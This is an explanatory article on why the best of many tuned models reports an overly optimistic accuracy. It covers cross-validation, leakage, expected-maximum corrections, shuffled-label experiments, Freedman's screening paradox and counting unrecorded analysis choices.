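# Why repeated tuning makes a model's measured accuracy too high, and how to correct for it

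## What the score of a tuned model measures

A predictive model is a rule that uses the known features of a case to guess something unknown about it, such as a car's fuel economy or a patient's diagnosis. People who build these models usually try many versions, score each one on data, and keep the version with the best score. They often publish that score as the model's accuracy, but on average it is too good. Part of the chosen version's advantage comes from real predictive skill, and part comes from a chance match with the data used for scoring, which won't carry over to new data.

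### Training error and prediction error

The textbook *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* teaches model scoring with a dataset called Auto, which lists the miles per gallon, horsepower, weight and a few other features of 392 cars. Suppose we want to predict miles per gallon from horsepower. The simplest approach is to fit a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the intercept and slope that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors over the cars.

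The first six cars in the file have between 130 and 198 horsepower and do between 15 and 18 miles per gallon. A least-squares line fitted to predict their mileage from their horsepower has an average squared error of 0.60. This is the training error, the average loss on the data used to fit the model. The loss is the penalty for one prediction, here the squared difference between predicted and actual mileage. The training error is a poor guide to how well the line predicts the mileage of other cars, because least squares picks the line with the smallest error on these six.

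A user of the model cares about the prediction error, which is the expected loss on new data from the same source. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, point out that a model's accuracy on future data will generally be lower, in expectation, than its accuracy on the data used to fit it, even when the family of models contains the true one. A score's optimism is the amount by which it overstates the model's performance on new data. Training error is very optimistic when the model is flexible. Cook, in the blog post *A subtle way to over-fit*, imagines 100 noisy points from a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 99 passes through every point, so its training error is zero. A polynomial of degree 49 fitted to half the points will also be perfect on that half, but terrible on the other.

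### Held-out data and cross-validation

The obvious remedy is to score the line on cars that played no part in fitting it. ISLP's *Cross-Validation and the Bootstrap*, a lab from the textbook's Python edition, does this with Auto: it fits the line to 196 cars and scores it on the other 196. The average squared miss is 23.62, which corresponds to a typical miss of a little under five miles per gallon. (The six cars above are all thirsty and much alike, hence their far smaller errors.)

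The held-out half is a validation set if the analyst uses it to compare versions and choose among them. A test set is data that the analyst uses only to score the final model, after making every choice. The difference is in how the analyst uses the data, so someone who scores five models on a "test set" and keeps the best has turned it into a validation set. *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) already describes the cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample without looking at it and then "plays without inhibition on what is left".

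Holding out half the cars leaves only half the data for fitting the line. K-fold cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and scoring. The analyst splits the data at random into k parts, or folds, of about equal size. With k = 10, Auto gives eight folds of 39 cars and two of 40. The analyst sets the first fold aside, fits the line to the other nine, records the loss on each car in the first fold, and then repeats this for each remaining fold. Every car then has one loss, from a line fitted without it, and the average of the 392 losses is the cross-validation score.

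The extreme form of cross-validation is leave-one-out, where each fold holds a single case. Among the six cars, leaving out the one with 198 horsepower gives a line that predicts 12.8 miles per gallon for it, but the car actually gets 15. Repeating this for each car and averaging the squared errors gives 1.67, nearly three times the training error of 0.60. The worked example *The Validation Set Approach* gives a leave-one-out score of 24.23 for the straight line on the whole file.

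Ten-fold cross-validation produces ten slightly different lines, but the analyst discards them and fits an eleventh to the full data. The score therefore describes the fitting method rather than any one line, a point that *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes for medical classifiers. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a stronger result for least-squares regression with normal, constant-variance noise. Once the features are fixed, the score is statistically independent of the true error of the line fitted to the full data, so a low score is no sign that this particular line is accurate. The score estimates the average error of the lines that the same method would produce from other samples of the same size.

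Cross-validation is a decent but noisy estimate of that average. It tends to overestimate the error slightly because each fit uses a little less data than the final one. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) call it nearly unbiased but often highly variable. The usual error bars also tend to understate the noise. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

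### Tuning parameters and configurations

In Auto, fuel economy might fall steeply at first as horsepower rises and then level off, so an analyst could fit a polynomial of degree two, three or higher instead of a straight line. Least squares sets the coefficients once the degree is given, but training error cannot help choose the degree, because each extra power of horsepower can only lower it. The degree is a tuning parameter (or hyperparameter), a setting that the analyst or a search program fixes before the fit. Other examples are the number of trees in a random forest and the strength of a penalty on large coefficients.

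The distinction between tuning parameters and ordinary ones is largely a matter of convenience. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) describes the usual arrangement as two nested loops. The inner loop fits the ordinary parameters to the training data, and the outer loop adjusts the tuning parameters to improve a validation score. Cook illustrates how small the difference is with a straight line whose intercept is fixed at some value, so that only the slope is fitted to the training data. The line is then scored on held-out data, and the process is repeated with other intercepts to find the one that scores best. Although this is formally model selection, it fits the intercept to the held-out data.

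The same reasoning applies to everything else that affects the predictions. An analyst might replace horsepower with its logarithm, drop a few unusual cars, or keep only the columns most strongly correlated with miles per gallon. The analyst could change any of these steps after seeing the scores. A configuration is therefore the full set of choices used to produce a model, including data preparation, algorithm and tuning-parameter values. For example, five polynomial degrees, each with raw or logged horsepower, make ten configurations.

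Another reason to include a filter that uses the outcome in the recipe is that the columns it selects vary from sample to sample. If the analyst runs the filter once on all the data and cross-validates only the regression that follows, every fold uses the same columns. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that the resampling then misses this variation and cannot measure the filter's effect, good or bad.

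### Why the winning score is too good

For polynomials of degree one to five, the leave-one-out scores on the Auto data set are 24.23, 19.25, 19.33, 19.42 and 19.03. Lower is better, so we would choose degree five. Is 19.03 a fair estimate of its prediction error?

Whether 19.03 is a good estimate of the model's prediction error depends on how the analyst chose degree five. If she chose it before seeing the data and never fitted anything else, the score is a nearly unbiased estimate, which means it would be too high for some samples of cars and too low for others, but about right on average. If she instead fitted all five configurations and reported the lowest score, that score is, averaged over many samples, below the prediction error of the configuration it belongs to. This is because each score is a true error plus some noise, and picking the lowest favours configurations whose noise happened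 to be negative.

The calculation cannot show the difference, because a cross-validation score depends only on the data and one configuration, not on the four rejected degrees. The same is true of every per-fit criterion (a score that comes from one fitted model alone), including AIC and Mallows's Cp, which adjust training error for the number of coefficients.

Cawley and Talbot used artificial data so that they could compute a classifier's true error rate. They trained the classifier on a fixed set of 256 cases, varied two tuning parameters over a fine grid, and scored every grid point on 100 different random validation sets of 64 cases each. Averaged over the 100 sets, the validation error across the grid almost exactly matched the true error, so the score was close to unbiased for each configuration. But when they picked the grid point with the lowest validation error on each set, as someone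 tuning a model would, the validation error at those points was strongly biased downwards. Both results came from the same scores, so the bias was caused by selecting the lowest one.

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) created training sets in which the features had the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier could do better than guessing. They tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise cross-validation error. The tuned scores still came out better than guessing, which on such data can only be luck.

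Choosing the best-scoring model does not always inflate its measured accuracy much. On Auto, the straight line's error is almost five points higher than degree two's, and a preference for the curve over the line probably owes little to chance. The errors for degrees two to five lie within 0.4 of one another, which is less than the 0.6 difference between the two estimates of the straight line's error, 23.62 and 24.23. That difference is only a rough yardstick, because the five degrees share the same cars and much of the same noise, which makes comparisons between them steadier than the individual scores. Still, it would be rash to treat degree five's narrow lead as established.

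### Flattering scores, worse choices and leaks

Selection-induced bias is the optimism in a reported score that arises because it was the best of several. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) traces discussion of it back to Stone, who distinguished using cross-validation to choose a predictor from using it to assess the chosen predictor. His 1974 paper did both with data from 27 satellites and treated the gap between the two results as a necessary correction for having selected the variables. The problem has therefore been known for about as long as modern cross-validation has existed.

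Tuning can make the validation error too low, and it can also lead to a worse choice of model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines both effects precisely. The incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far in a search. When the degrees are tried in order on Auto, the incumbents are degree one, then two, then five. "Meta-overfitting" is the incumbent's true error minus its validation error, or how far the validation error understates the true error. "Overtuning" is the incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point. It is positive when further search has replaced a better model with a worse one.

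Some invented true errors show that a score can be too low whether or not the search chose a worse model. If degree five's true error is 19.5 and degree two's is 19.3, the reported 19.03 is too low by 0.47, and the search has also raised the true error by 0.2 by moving on from degree two. If degree two's true error is 19.8 instead, the reported score is still too low by 0.47, but the search chose the better model. Schneider and colleagues find that a gap between validation and true error is necessary for overtuning but not sufficient. In the first case, a fresh test set would reveal the 0.47 gap but would not undo the 0.2 increase in true error.

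The other problem is leakage, in which the model is fitted using information from the held-out cases. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured several kinds of leak by running each analysis twice on the same split, once with the leak and once without. He left out tuning so that a search over tuning parameters could not inflate the scores further. He scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. To test feature selection, he added at least 150 columns of pure noise to each of eight data sets and used a filter to keep up to 25 columns that best separated the classes. Running the filter on all the data before the split, including the held-out labels, raised the apparent AUC by 1.93 percentage points on average. Rescaling the features with means and variances from all the data, which uses no labels, changed it by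 about a hundredth of a point.

The filter's result comes from a stress test, because the data included noise columns. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that the same mistake had a negligible effect across ordinary tabular data sets, but made a difference of about 1.8 points on average where there was more than one feature for every ten cases. So the risk comes mainly from steps that use the outcome and have many columns to choose from. Rescaling is still better done inside the training part, and Sharma warns against taking his result to mean that every step that ignores labels is safe to do outside it.

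Sources use the word "leakage" differently. Roth calls picking the configuration with the best test score "selection leakage", whereas *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) uses "leakage" for, among other things, preprocessing or feature selection on training and test data together. Either usage is defensible, but calling both problems leakage can hide the fact that they need different fixes. Leaking feature selection is fixed by rerunning it within each training part. If an analyst does that with every step for each of her five configurations, no single fit has a leak, but the lowest of the five error scores is still, on average, too low.

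## How much the best of many scores overstates

Suppose two classifiers each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is equally likely to score 67% or 73% on a small validation set. Each score is right on average. If the two scores are independent, the higher one is 73% three times in four and 67% otherwise. An analyst who always reports the higher score will therefore report 71.5% on average, which overstates the true accuracy by 1.5 points.

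### Why the bias runs in one direction

The same thing happens with any number of configurations, whatever their true errors. Call the true errors μ₁ to μ_K and the scores m₁ to m_K, and suppose that each score is unbiased, so that m₁ averages μ₁ over many validation sets, and so on. On any one validation set, the lowest score is no higher than m₁. Its average over many sets is therefore no higher than μ₁. The same reasoning applies to every other true error, including the smallest, so:

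E[min(m₁, …, m_K)] ≤ min(μ₁, …, μ_K)

Here E is the average over validation sets. This is a special case of Jensen's inequality. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) use Jensen's inequality in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* to prove that the cross-validation score of the best configuration is optimistic. The proof holds whether or not the scores are independent, and whatever their distribution. For accuracy, where higher is better, the inequality reverses, so the highest score is on average at least as high as the highest true accuracy.

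The inequality compares the winning score with the best configuration's true accuracy, but the analyst may have picked a different configuration. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates comparison with the best from comparison with the one chosen, for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the one with the best result. Regret is the true value lost by not picking the best version. Adding it to the winning score's excess over the best true value gives the score's excess over the winner's own true value. Suppose the best configuration has a true accuracy of 72%, but the analyst picks one with 71% because it scored 75%. The score is 3 points above the best true accuracy and the regret is 1 point, so the score is 4 points above the accuracy she will get. Since regret is never negative, the score exceeds the chosen configuration's true accuracy by at least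 as much as it exceeds the best true accuracy.

### The expected maximum of K scores

Jensen's inequality gives only the direction of the bias. Its size depends on how the scores scatter. In the simplest case, all K configurations have the same true accuracy, and their scores are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error. The bias is then the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). That maximum has no simple exact formula, but numerical integration gives it precisely. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

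Blom's approximation, from 1958, is easier to compute:

expected maximum of K draws ≈ Φ⁻¹((K − α) / (K − 2α + 1)), with α = 0.375

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p, and any statistics program can compute it. The approximation gives 1.55 for ten draws and 2.50 for a hundred. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* conservatively sets α to 0.5, which raises the two values to 1.64 and 2.58.

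Textbooks often give √(2 ln K) instead. It grows at the right rate for very large K, but it is too high as an estimate. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compare it with exact values. For 50 draws it gives 2.80 when the exact value is 2.25, and for 500 it gives 3.53 when the exact value is 3.04. Even for a million draws it gives 5.26 when the exact value is 4.86. They recommend dropping it unless the number of draws is "fantastically large".

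Suppose every configuration has a true accuracy of 70% and the analyst scores each one on 200 cases. The standard error of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best of 10 overstates the accuracy by about 5.0 points, the best of 100 by 8.1 and the best of 1,000 by 10.5. (These figures use a normal approximation, which makes the last one about a third of a point too high.) On average, the best of 100 gets about 156 of the 200 cases right, but it would average only 140 on 200 new cases. A configuration picked in advance would have less than a 1% chance of getting at least 156 right.

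The first ten attempts add 5.0 points to the bias, the next 90 add 3.1, and the next 900 add 2.4. Because the bias grows so slowly, miscounting the attempts changes the estimate only a little. If the analyst remembers 100 attempts but made 200, the bias is 8.9 points instead of 8.1. The calculation assumes that the scores did not affect which configurations she tried. If early scores guide later attempts, the bias can grow differently.

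The table gives the overstatement in percentage points for this example and two variations on it.

| Configurations tried | Expected maximum, in standard errors | 200 cases, independent scores | 200 cases, correlation 0.9 | 20,000 cases, independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

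Tsamardinos and colleagues list four things that determine the size of the bias: the number of configurations, the correlation between their performance, the sample size, and how far the best configuration outperforms the rest. The last three can easily matter more than the number of configurations.

Independent scores are close to the worst case in practice, because configurations scored on the same cases tend to get many of the same ones right. The two classifiers at the start of this section follow an example that *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces from a 2006 paper on decision analysis. If their scores are perfectly correlated, both are 67% or both are 73%, so the higher score averages 70% and the bias disappears.

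With a weaker correlation, part of each score's error is common to all the configurations and part is its own. For example, a validation set that happens to contain easy cases raises every score. This common error does not affect which configuration wins, and it averages zero over many validation sets, so only the separate errors create the bias. When every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the separate errors is √(1 − ρ) times the standard error, and the bias shrinks by the same factor. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, split the error in the same way to model how a program chooses among rewritten instructions for a language model.

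With ρ = 0.9 the factor is 0.32, so the best of 100 scores overstates accuracy by 2.6 points instead of 8.1. That is slightly less than the bias from picking the best of three independent configurations. When two classifiers with 70% accuracy have a correlation of 0.9, one is right and the other wrong on only about 8 of the 200 cases, compared with about 84 if they were independent. Neighbouring settings of one tuning parameter may well be that similar, but two unrelated algorithms are less likely to be.

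A larger validation set reduces the bias by making every score less noisy. With 20,000 cases, the standard error is 0.32 points and the best of 100 independent configurations overstates by 0.8 points. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, study this case of K models on one shared validation set. The winner's surplus of lucky right answers grows only with the square root of the number of cases. In the example, it grows from about 16 answers in 200 to about 160 in 20,000, so it falls from about 8% of the cases to 0.8%. Trying 100 independent configurations with no more bias than 10 would have on 200 cases requires about 530 cases.

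Many real validation sets are much smaller than that. Tsamardinos and colleagues cite an earlier study on real data in which the AUC of the best configuration was often 5% to 10% too high when there were fewer than 100 cases.

Hu and Tang recently tested this kind of calculation. A Qwen language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and a program kept the best one if it scored higher than the original on a small set of tasks. The researchers then measured the gain again on 600 other tasks. They predicted the overstatement from the noise in the scores, the correlation between them, and pilot data on how much rewrites really help. Over 72 first-round choices, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 selection tasks, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The predictions were 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. They agreed with the results only on average. With 16 tasks, the predicted overstatement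 was 5.9 in one setting and 7.0 in another, while the observed values were 1.9 and 12.9. Each of those averages covered only four to six choices.

### Why a clear leader removes most of the bias

All the calculations for the 70% example assume that the configurations are equally accurate, so only luck separates their scores. If one configuration is so much better that it wins on every validation set, the analyst picks it whether or not it was lucky this time. Its score is then an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, no matter how many other configurations were tried.

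Smaller real differences between configurations can also reduce the bias. The winner can be no luckier than the luckiest configuration, and when all configurations are equally good, the winner is the luckiest one. For the same amount of noise, the bias is therefore largest when they are equally good, and de la Pena and colleagues prove that differences between the models can only reduce it.

In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values and always picked the one with the highest estimate. When the true values were equal, that estimate was too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The bias fell to 0.54 when the gap between options was one standard error, 0.21 when it was two and 0.07 when it was three. Their original 2006 paper, the source of the example with two options, gave 0.22 for a gap of one standard error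 because of a simulation error. A gap of that size therefore removes about a third of the bias, not three quarters as first reported. On 200 cases, one standard error is about 3 points of accuracy, so the leader needs to be well ahead of its rivals before the bias in its score becomes small.

Suppose one configuration in the 70% example has a true accuracy of 85%, and the other 99 still have 70%. The best of the 99 scores about 78% on average, and the 85% configuration gets the top score roughly 99 times in 100. The average overstatement falls from 8.1 points to about 0.2. Most of the remaining overstatement comes from the rare validation sets on which a 70% configuration wins with a score in the eighties.

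Many searches have no candidate that is clearly better than the rest. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* reports a simulation with 100 observations in which each candidate model used a single feature to predict an outcome, and at most one feature had any real effect. The bias from selecting the best score was negligible with two candidates. With 100 candidates, it was large enough to matter until the useful feature's coefficient reached about 0.3. Because the feature and the outcome both had a variance of one, that coefficient means the feature explained about 9% of the variance in the outcome. In a related simulation where no feature had any effect, the best score closely followed the formula for the expected maximum as the number of candidates grew. The same formula can also correct a winning score.

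### 124 classifiers with nothing to predict

In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) measured the bias for the kind of search a biostatistician might run. They used microarray data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample. One data set covered 2,000 genes in 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissues, and the other covered 5,908 genes in 52 prostate cancers and 50 normal tissues. With so few samples and so many genes, classifiers can easily fit chance patterns.

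Boulesteix and Strobl tried ten standard classification methods, including nearest neighbours, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. Six used only a limited number of genes, and for these they varied the number and tried three ways of ranking the genes. For some methods they also tried several values of a tuning parameter. For nearest neighbours, they combined five gene counts, three rankings and three neighbourhood sizes, which made 45 variants. The ten methods together had 124 variants, and they estimated each variant's error rate by five-fold cross-validation.

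On the real data, error rates ranged from 11% to over 35% for colon cancer and from about 6% to 24% for prostate cancer. Shrunken centroids, the best method for colon cancer, was among the worst for prostate cancer, with an error rate of 21%. An analyst therefore has good reason to try several methods, and Boulesteix and Strobl say it would be unwise to try only one.

To find out how much of a low error rate could be luck, they shuffled the labels "tumour" and "normal" among the tissues 20 times for each data set. Shuffling removes any link between genes and disease but keeps the gene measurements and the correlations among them. They balanced the shuffles so that no new labelling resembled the true one. They then ran all 124 variants on each shuffled data set and recorded the lowest error rate.

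The median of the lowest error rates was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data, although there was nothing to predict in either. The prostate result is easier to interpret because the two classes are almost equal in size, so no classifier can expect to do much better than 50%. The median lowest error rate was about 9 points below that. In the colon data, a classifier that calls every tissue a tumour has an error rate of only 35%, so comparing 31% with 50% would exaggerate the effect of luck. The best classifier's error rate was still at least 4 points too low.

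These results are roughly consistent with the expected maximum. With 102 tissues and an error rate near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points, so the lowest of 124 independent error rates would be about 13 points too low. The bias in the prostate data was smaller, as it should be when many of the variants make similar predictions.

Boulesteix and Strobl also separated the effects of tuning, gene selection and choice of method. The table shows the median lowest error rate on shuffled labels when the analyst optimises only some of these choices and fixes the others in advance. In the columns for all ten methods, the optimised choices include the method, except in the first row.

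| Choices the analyst optimises | Colon, nearest neighbours only | Colon, all ten methods | Prostate, nearest neighbours only | Prostate, all ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (median of all scores) | 45% | 43% | 52% | 52% |
| Tuning parameters | 41% | 34% | 50% | 46% |
| Tuning parameters and number of genes | 38% | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| Tuning parameters and gene ranking | 37% | 33% | 45% | 43% |
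| Number of genes and gene ranking | 36% | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| All three | 33% | 31% | 43% | 41% |

Within one method, the choices of tuning parameters, number of genes and gene ranking contributed about equally to the bias. For nearest neighbours on the colon data, optimising all three lowered the measured error rate by 12 points, and holding any one of them fixed made that reduction 3 to 5 points smaller.

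Boulesteix and Strobl conclude that the choice of method contributes most to the bias. Picking the best of ten methods, each with a single reasonable setting, already produced much of the bias, and further tuning added only moderately to it. This is probably partly because different methods make different mistakes, while settings of the same method give more correlated results. Four settings of the random forest, for example, all had an error rate of 18% on the real colon data, so trying all four added little chance of a luckily low error rate. On the shuffled colon data, some methods also had a real advantage because they tended to predict the larger class.

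The ranking of the contributions still depends partly on the order in which they are counted. On the shuffled colon data, the lowest error rate among the 45 variants of nearest neighbours was 33%, and adding the other nine methods lowered this only to 31%. The first few attempts cause most of the bias, so whichever choice is counted first will seem the most harmful. An analyst who sticks to one method but tunes it freely can still report an error rate that is too low.

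A further test with the true labels showed how the best score can hide the accuracy lost by using a small sample. Boulesteix and Strobl drew random subsamples containing 60% to 95% of the tissues and recorded the lowest of the 124 error rates each time. Classifiers normally get worse with less data, but the lowest error rate stayed at about 12–13% for colon cancer and 5–6% for prostate cancer at every sample size. With fewer tissues, each classifier was less accurate, but the measured error rates were also noisier, so the lowest one was further below its true value, which roughly offset the loss of accuracy.

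When there is no fresh data for a final test, they suggest reporting the lowest error rate next to the one from shuffled labels. For colon cancer, the analyst would report that the genes reduced the lowest error rate from 31% to 11%. This comparison accounts for the number of variants and the sizes of the classes, and shows that the genes carry real information about the disease, but it does not give the winner's true error rate. Adding the 12-point drop on shuffled labels to the 11% would probably overcorrect, because the methods do differ on the true labels and a score near 11% is less noisy than one near 43%.

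Few statisticians would run all 124 variants, so Boulesteix and Strobl think their result may overstate the bias in a typical study. They think the result may also understate the bias, because they left out other possible sources, such as trying several criteria for filtering out genes at the start.

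## Counting the attempts, including those nobody recorded

Boulesteix and Strobl knew that their lowest error rate was the best of 124 because they had planned all 124 variants. Few analysts know how many variants they tried. Most try things over several weeks, keep the code that worked, and report the final configuration, perhaps with the grid of tuning-parameter values that a program searched. Their other decisions are hidden choices, which the data influenced but nobody counts among the models tried.

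### What belongs on the list

Suppose an analyst predicts fuel economy from the Auto data with a program that compares five polynomial degrees. Before running it, she switched to the logarithm of horsepower because the errors looked smaller. She also removed four unusual cars and tried two ways of filling gaps in a column. She would probably report five attempts, although she made more.

Some attempts are easy to miss because the configuration hardly changes. Many algorithms use random numbers, so the same configuration gives a slightly different model for each random seed. An analyst who runs ten seeds and reports the best score has made ten attempts. Reshuffling the cross-validation folds until the score improves is worse, because the configuration stays the same and the whole improvement is luck. Choosing the metric after seeing the results also counts, since an analyst who computes accuracy,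 AUC and two other measures and emphasizes the most flattering one has picked the best of four.

When she stops matters too. If she stops as soon as the error falls below 19, the reported error will be below 19 no matter how good the model is. A run she cancels halfway because the first folds look bad also belongs on the list, since she rejected it based on its results.

Attempts most often go unrecorded during preprocessing, the work done on the data before training. In *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) treat each preprocessing setting as a tuning parameter, which the analyst either fixes in advance or tunes. Trying a few options by hand and keeping the one that scores best is also tuning. Sauer and colleagues think many users don't realise this, and so neither report the attempts nor allow for them when they evaluate the model.

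Whether the analyst tunes a step is a separate matter from whether the step estimates anything from the data. The table gives some examples.

| Preprocessing step | What the step estimates from the training data | When the analyst is tuning it |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps with the column mean | The mean | She compares scores using the mean, the median and complete rows only |
| Taking logarithms | Nothing | She compares scores with and without logarithms |
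| Rescaling a feature | Its mean and standard deviation | She compares scores with and without rescaling |
| Keeping the features most related to the outcome | Which features to keep | She compares scores for 10, 20 and 50 features |

A preprocessing step counts as an attempt if the analyst chose it for its score, regardless of how much it requires her to estimate from the data. Taking logarithms can therefore count even though it requires no estimates, while rescaling, which requires two per feature, doesn't count if she had always planned to do it.

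Removing cases needs a separate note because it can change what the score describes. If the analyst drops the four cars with the largest errors from both fitting and scoring, the error will fall even if the model is no better, because the new score covers an easier set of cars. She can't use the same rule to exclude a new car, since she can't calculate its error until she knows its mileage.

### One analysis can still be one of many

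Suppose a data set has ten features. An analyst plots the outcome against each one, picks the feature with the clearest trend, and fits a single regression. Although she fitted only one model, its score is still too high. In another sample, a different feature might have shown the clearest trend, and she would have used that one. Comparing the plots was roughly equivalent to fitting ten regressions and keeping the best.

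Gelman and Loken made this argument about scientific studies in *The garden of forking paths* (2013). A researcher can state a hypothesis in advance, run one analysis, and still have a multiple-comparisons problem, because the hypothesis rarely settles which cases to exclude or how to code each variable. If the researcher makes these choices after seeing the data, different data could have led to different choices that would have seemed just as reasonable.

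So a choice counts if the analyst might have chosen differently with different data from the same source. If she takes logarithms because everyone in her field does, the choice doesn't count. Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I tried a bunch of things*, give an example from their work on brain recordings. The original study had used only the trials in which people answered correctly. They included all trials to have more data, and because they decided this without looking at any results, it could not have inflated their scores. They also describe blind analysis, in which physicists prevent the same problem by settling the details of the analysis without seeing the result of interest.

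This test makes the attempts harder to count because some of them were never run. Suppose the Auto analyst scored 14 configurations out of a possible 60, given five degrees, raw or logged horsepower, unusual cars in or out, and three ways of filling gaps. She can report both numbers. If the configurations are equally good and their scores are independent, the highest of 14 scores exceeds its true value by 1.70 standard errors on average, and the highest of 60 by 2.32. For the classifiers with 70% accuracy and 200 validation cases, that is 5.5 or 7.5 percentage points. The range is wide, but either figure is closer to the truth than the zero bias implied by reporting one model as if it were the only candidate.

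### Freedman's screen and the price of dropped terms

In *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983), the statistician David Freedman showed how much one unreported round of selection can distort results. He generated tables of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns. He used one column as the outcome and the other 50 as features, so no feature had any real relation to the outcome. He fitted a regression with all 50 features, kept those that passed a loose significance test (a p-value below 0.25), and fitted a second regression to the same data using only those.

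Freedman repeated this ten times. Alexej repeated it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox* (2017) and averaged the results. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, and F is the statistic for testing whether the features explain any of it. With pure noise, F should be about 1.

| | All 50 features | Features that passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
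| p-value | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first regression explains half the variance but doesn't give a false positive, because 50 noise features should explain about half the variance in 100 rows, and the F-test allows for that. The second looks like a discovery, but it would predict new data no better than the outcome's average. Freedman concluded that with many unrelated variables and no clear plan, standard methods lead to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

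The F-test is wrong here because it counts only the features in the final model. In ordinary regression, each estimated coefficient uses one degree of freedom. On average, 12.5 of the 50 noise features pass the screen. Picking 12 or 13 noise features in advance would have explained about 12.5% of the variance, but the screened ones explain 31%, as much as 31 noise features picked in advance. Choosing the model by screening therefore used about 18 additional degrees of freedom, called search degrees of freedom, which the F-test omits.

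The biostatistician Harrell (1999) advises analysts to decide at the start how many degrees of freedom they can use and where to use them, for example for curved relationships or interactions between features. He also warns that terms the analyst examined and then dropped still count, as "phantom degrees of freedom". If she fits a degree-five polynomial, decides from the result that degree two is enough, and then tests the degree-two model, she should count five coefficients in that test.

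This rule counts all 50 features in the second regression of Freedman's experiment, including those dropped after the first. F then falls from over 3 to about 0.45, and the result is no longer significant. The correction is somewhat too large, since F for noise should be near 1, but it errs on the side of caution. Standard software counts only the features that were kept. *Honest confidence intervals for the error variance in stepwise regression* gives a stock-market example in which an automatic procedure picked 17 predictors from 51 candidates. The model had an R² of 0.91 and a p-value below 0.0001, but the test counted only the 17 chosen predictors.

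A stricter screen doesn't solve the problem. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran stepwise regression, which adds and removes features one at a time, on data sets with 40 rows and 20 noise features. With a threshold of 0.15, the 95% confidence intervals for the coefficients it kept contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. With a threshold of 0.05, they would never contain zero, because a feature is kept only if its interval excludes zero. Estimates of real but weak effects are also too large. When one feature had a true coefficient of 0.05, its average estimate in the models that kept it was 0.168, because stepwise regression kept it mainly in samples that happened to exaggerate its effect.

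Harrell's rule works when the analyst can express what she dropped as coefficients. It provides no way to count an outlier rule, or a switch from regression to a random forest. Faraway's approach in *On the Cost of Data Analysis* (1992) is more general, because it treats the whole analysis as part of the estimation. The analyst draws rows at random from her data, with replacement, to make a new data set of the same size, and repeats every step on it, from the outlier check to the final fit. She does this many times, with a new draw each time. The spread of the results includes the variation from making different choices on different data. But she has to write each choice as a rule that a computer can follow, because she can't look at a plot and use her judgement a thousand times.

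### Forty classifiers on scrambled brain recordings

Freedman judged his regressions on the data used to fit them, whereas Hosseini and colleagues selected their models by cross-validation. They used electrical recordings from the scalps of 24 people who had watched rapid streams of letters, each containing one or two digits. The classifier had to tell from a recording whether the stream had contained one digit or two. The researchers shuffled the labels within each person's data, which removed any real relationship between the recordings and the labels.

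In their first simulation, they split the 24 people at random into two groups of 12. They tried 40 configurations on one group, combining four kinds of classifier with ten strengths of regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple). They scored each configuration by five-fold cross-validation, using the AUC averaged over many pairs of time points in the recording. They then scored the highest-scoring configuration on the other 12 people, whose data served as the test set (they call it a "lock box").

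The researchers did this 1,000 times, like 1,000 scientists who each try 40 things and report the best. The best attempts had an average AUC of 0.516 on the first group and 0.500, exactly chance, on the test set. The gap is small, but many real effects in this field are also small. In one run, which the researchers picked by hand as an illustration, the best attempt seemed to detect the digits long after they had left the screen. In a real study, researchers could mistake that for a trace of working memory.

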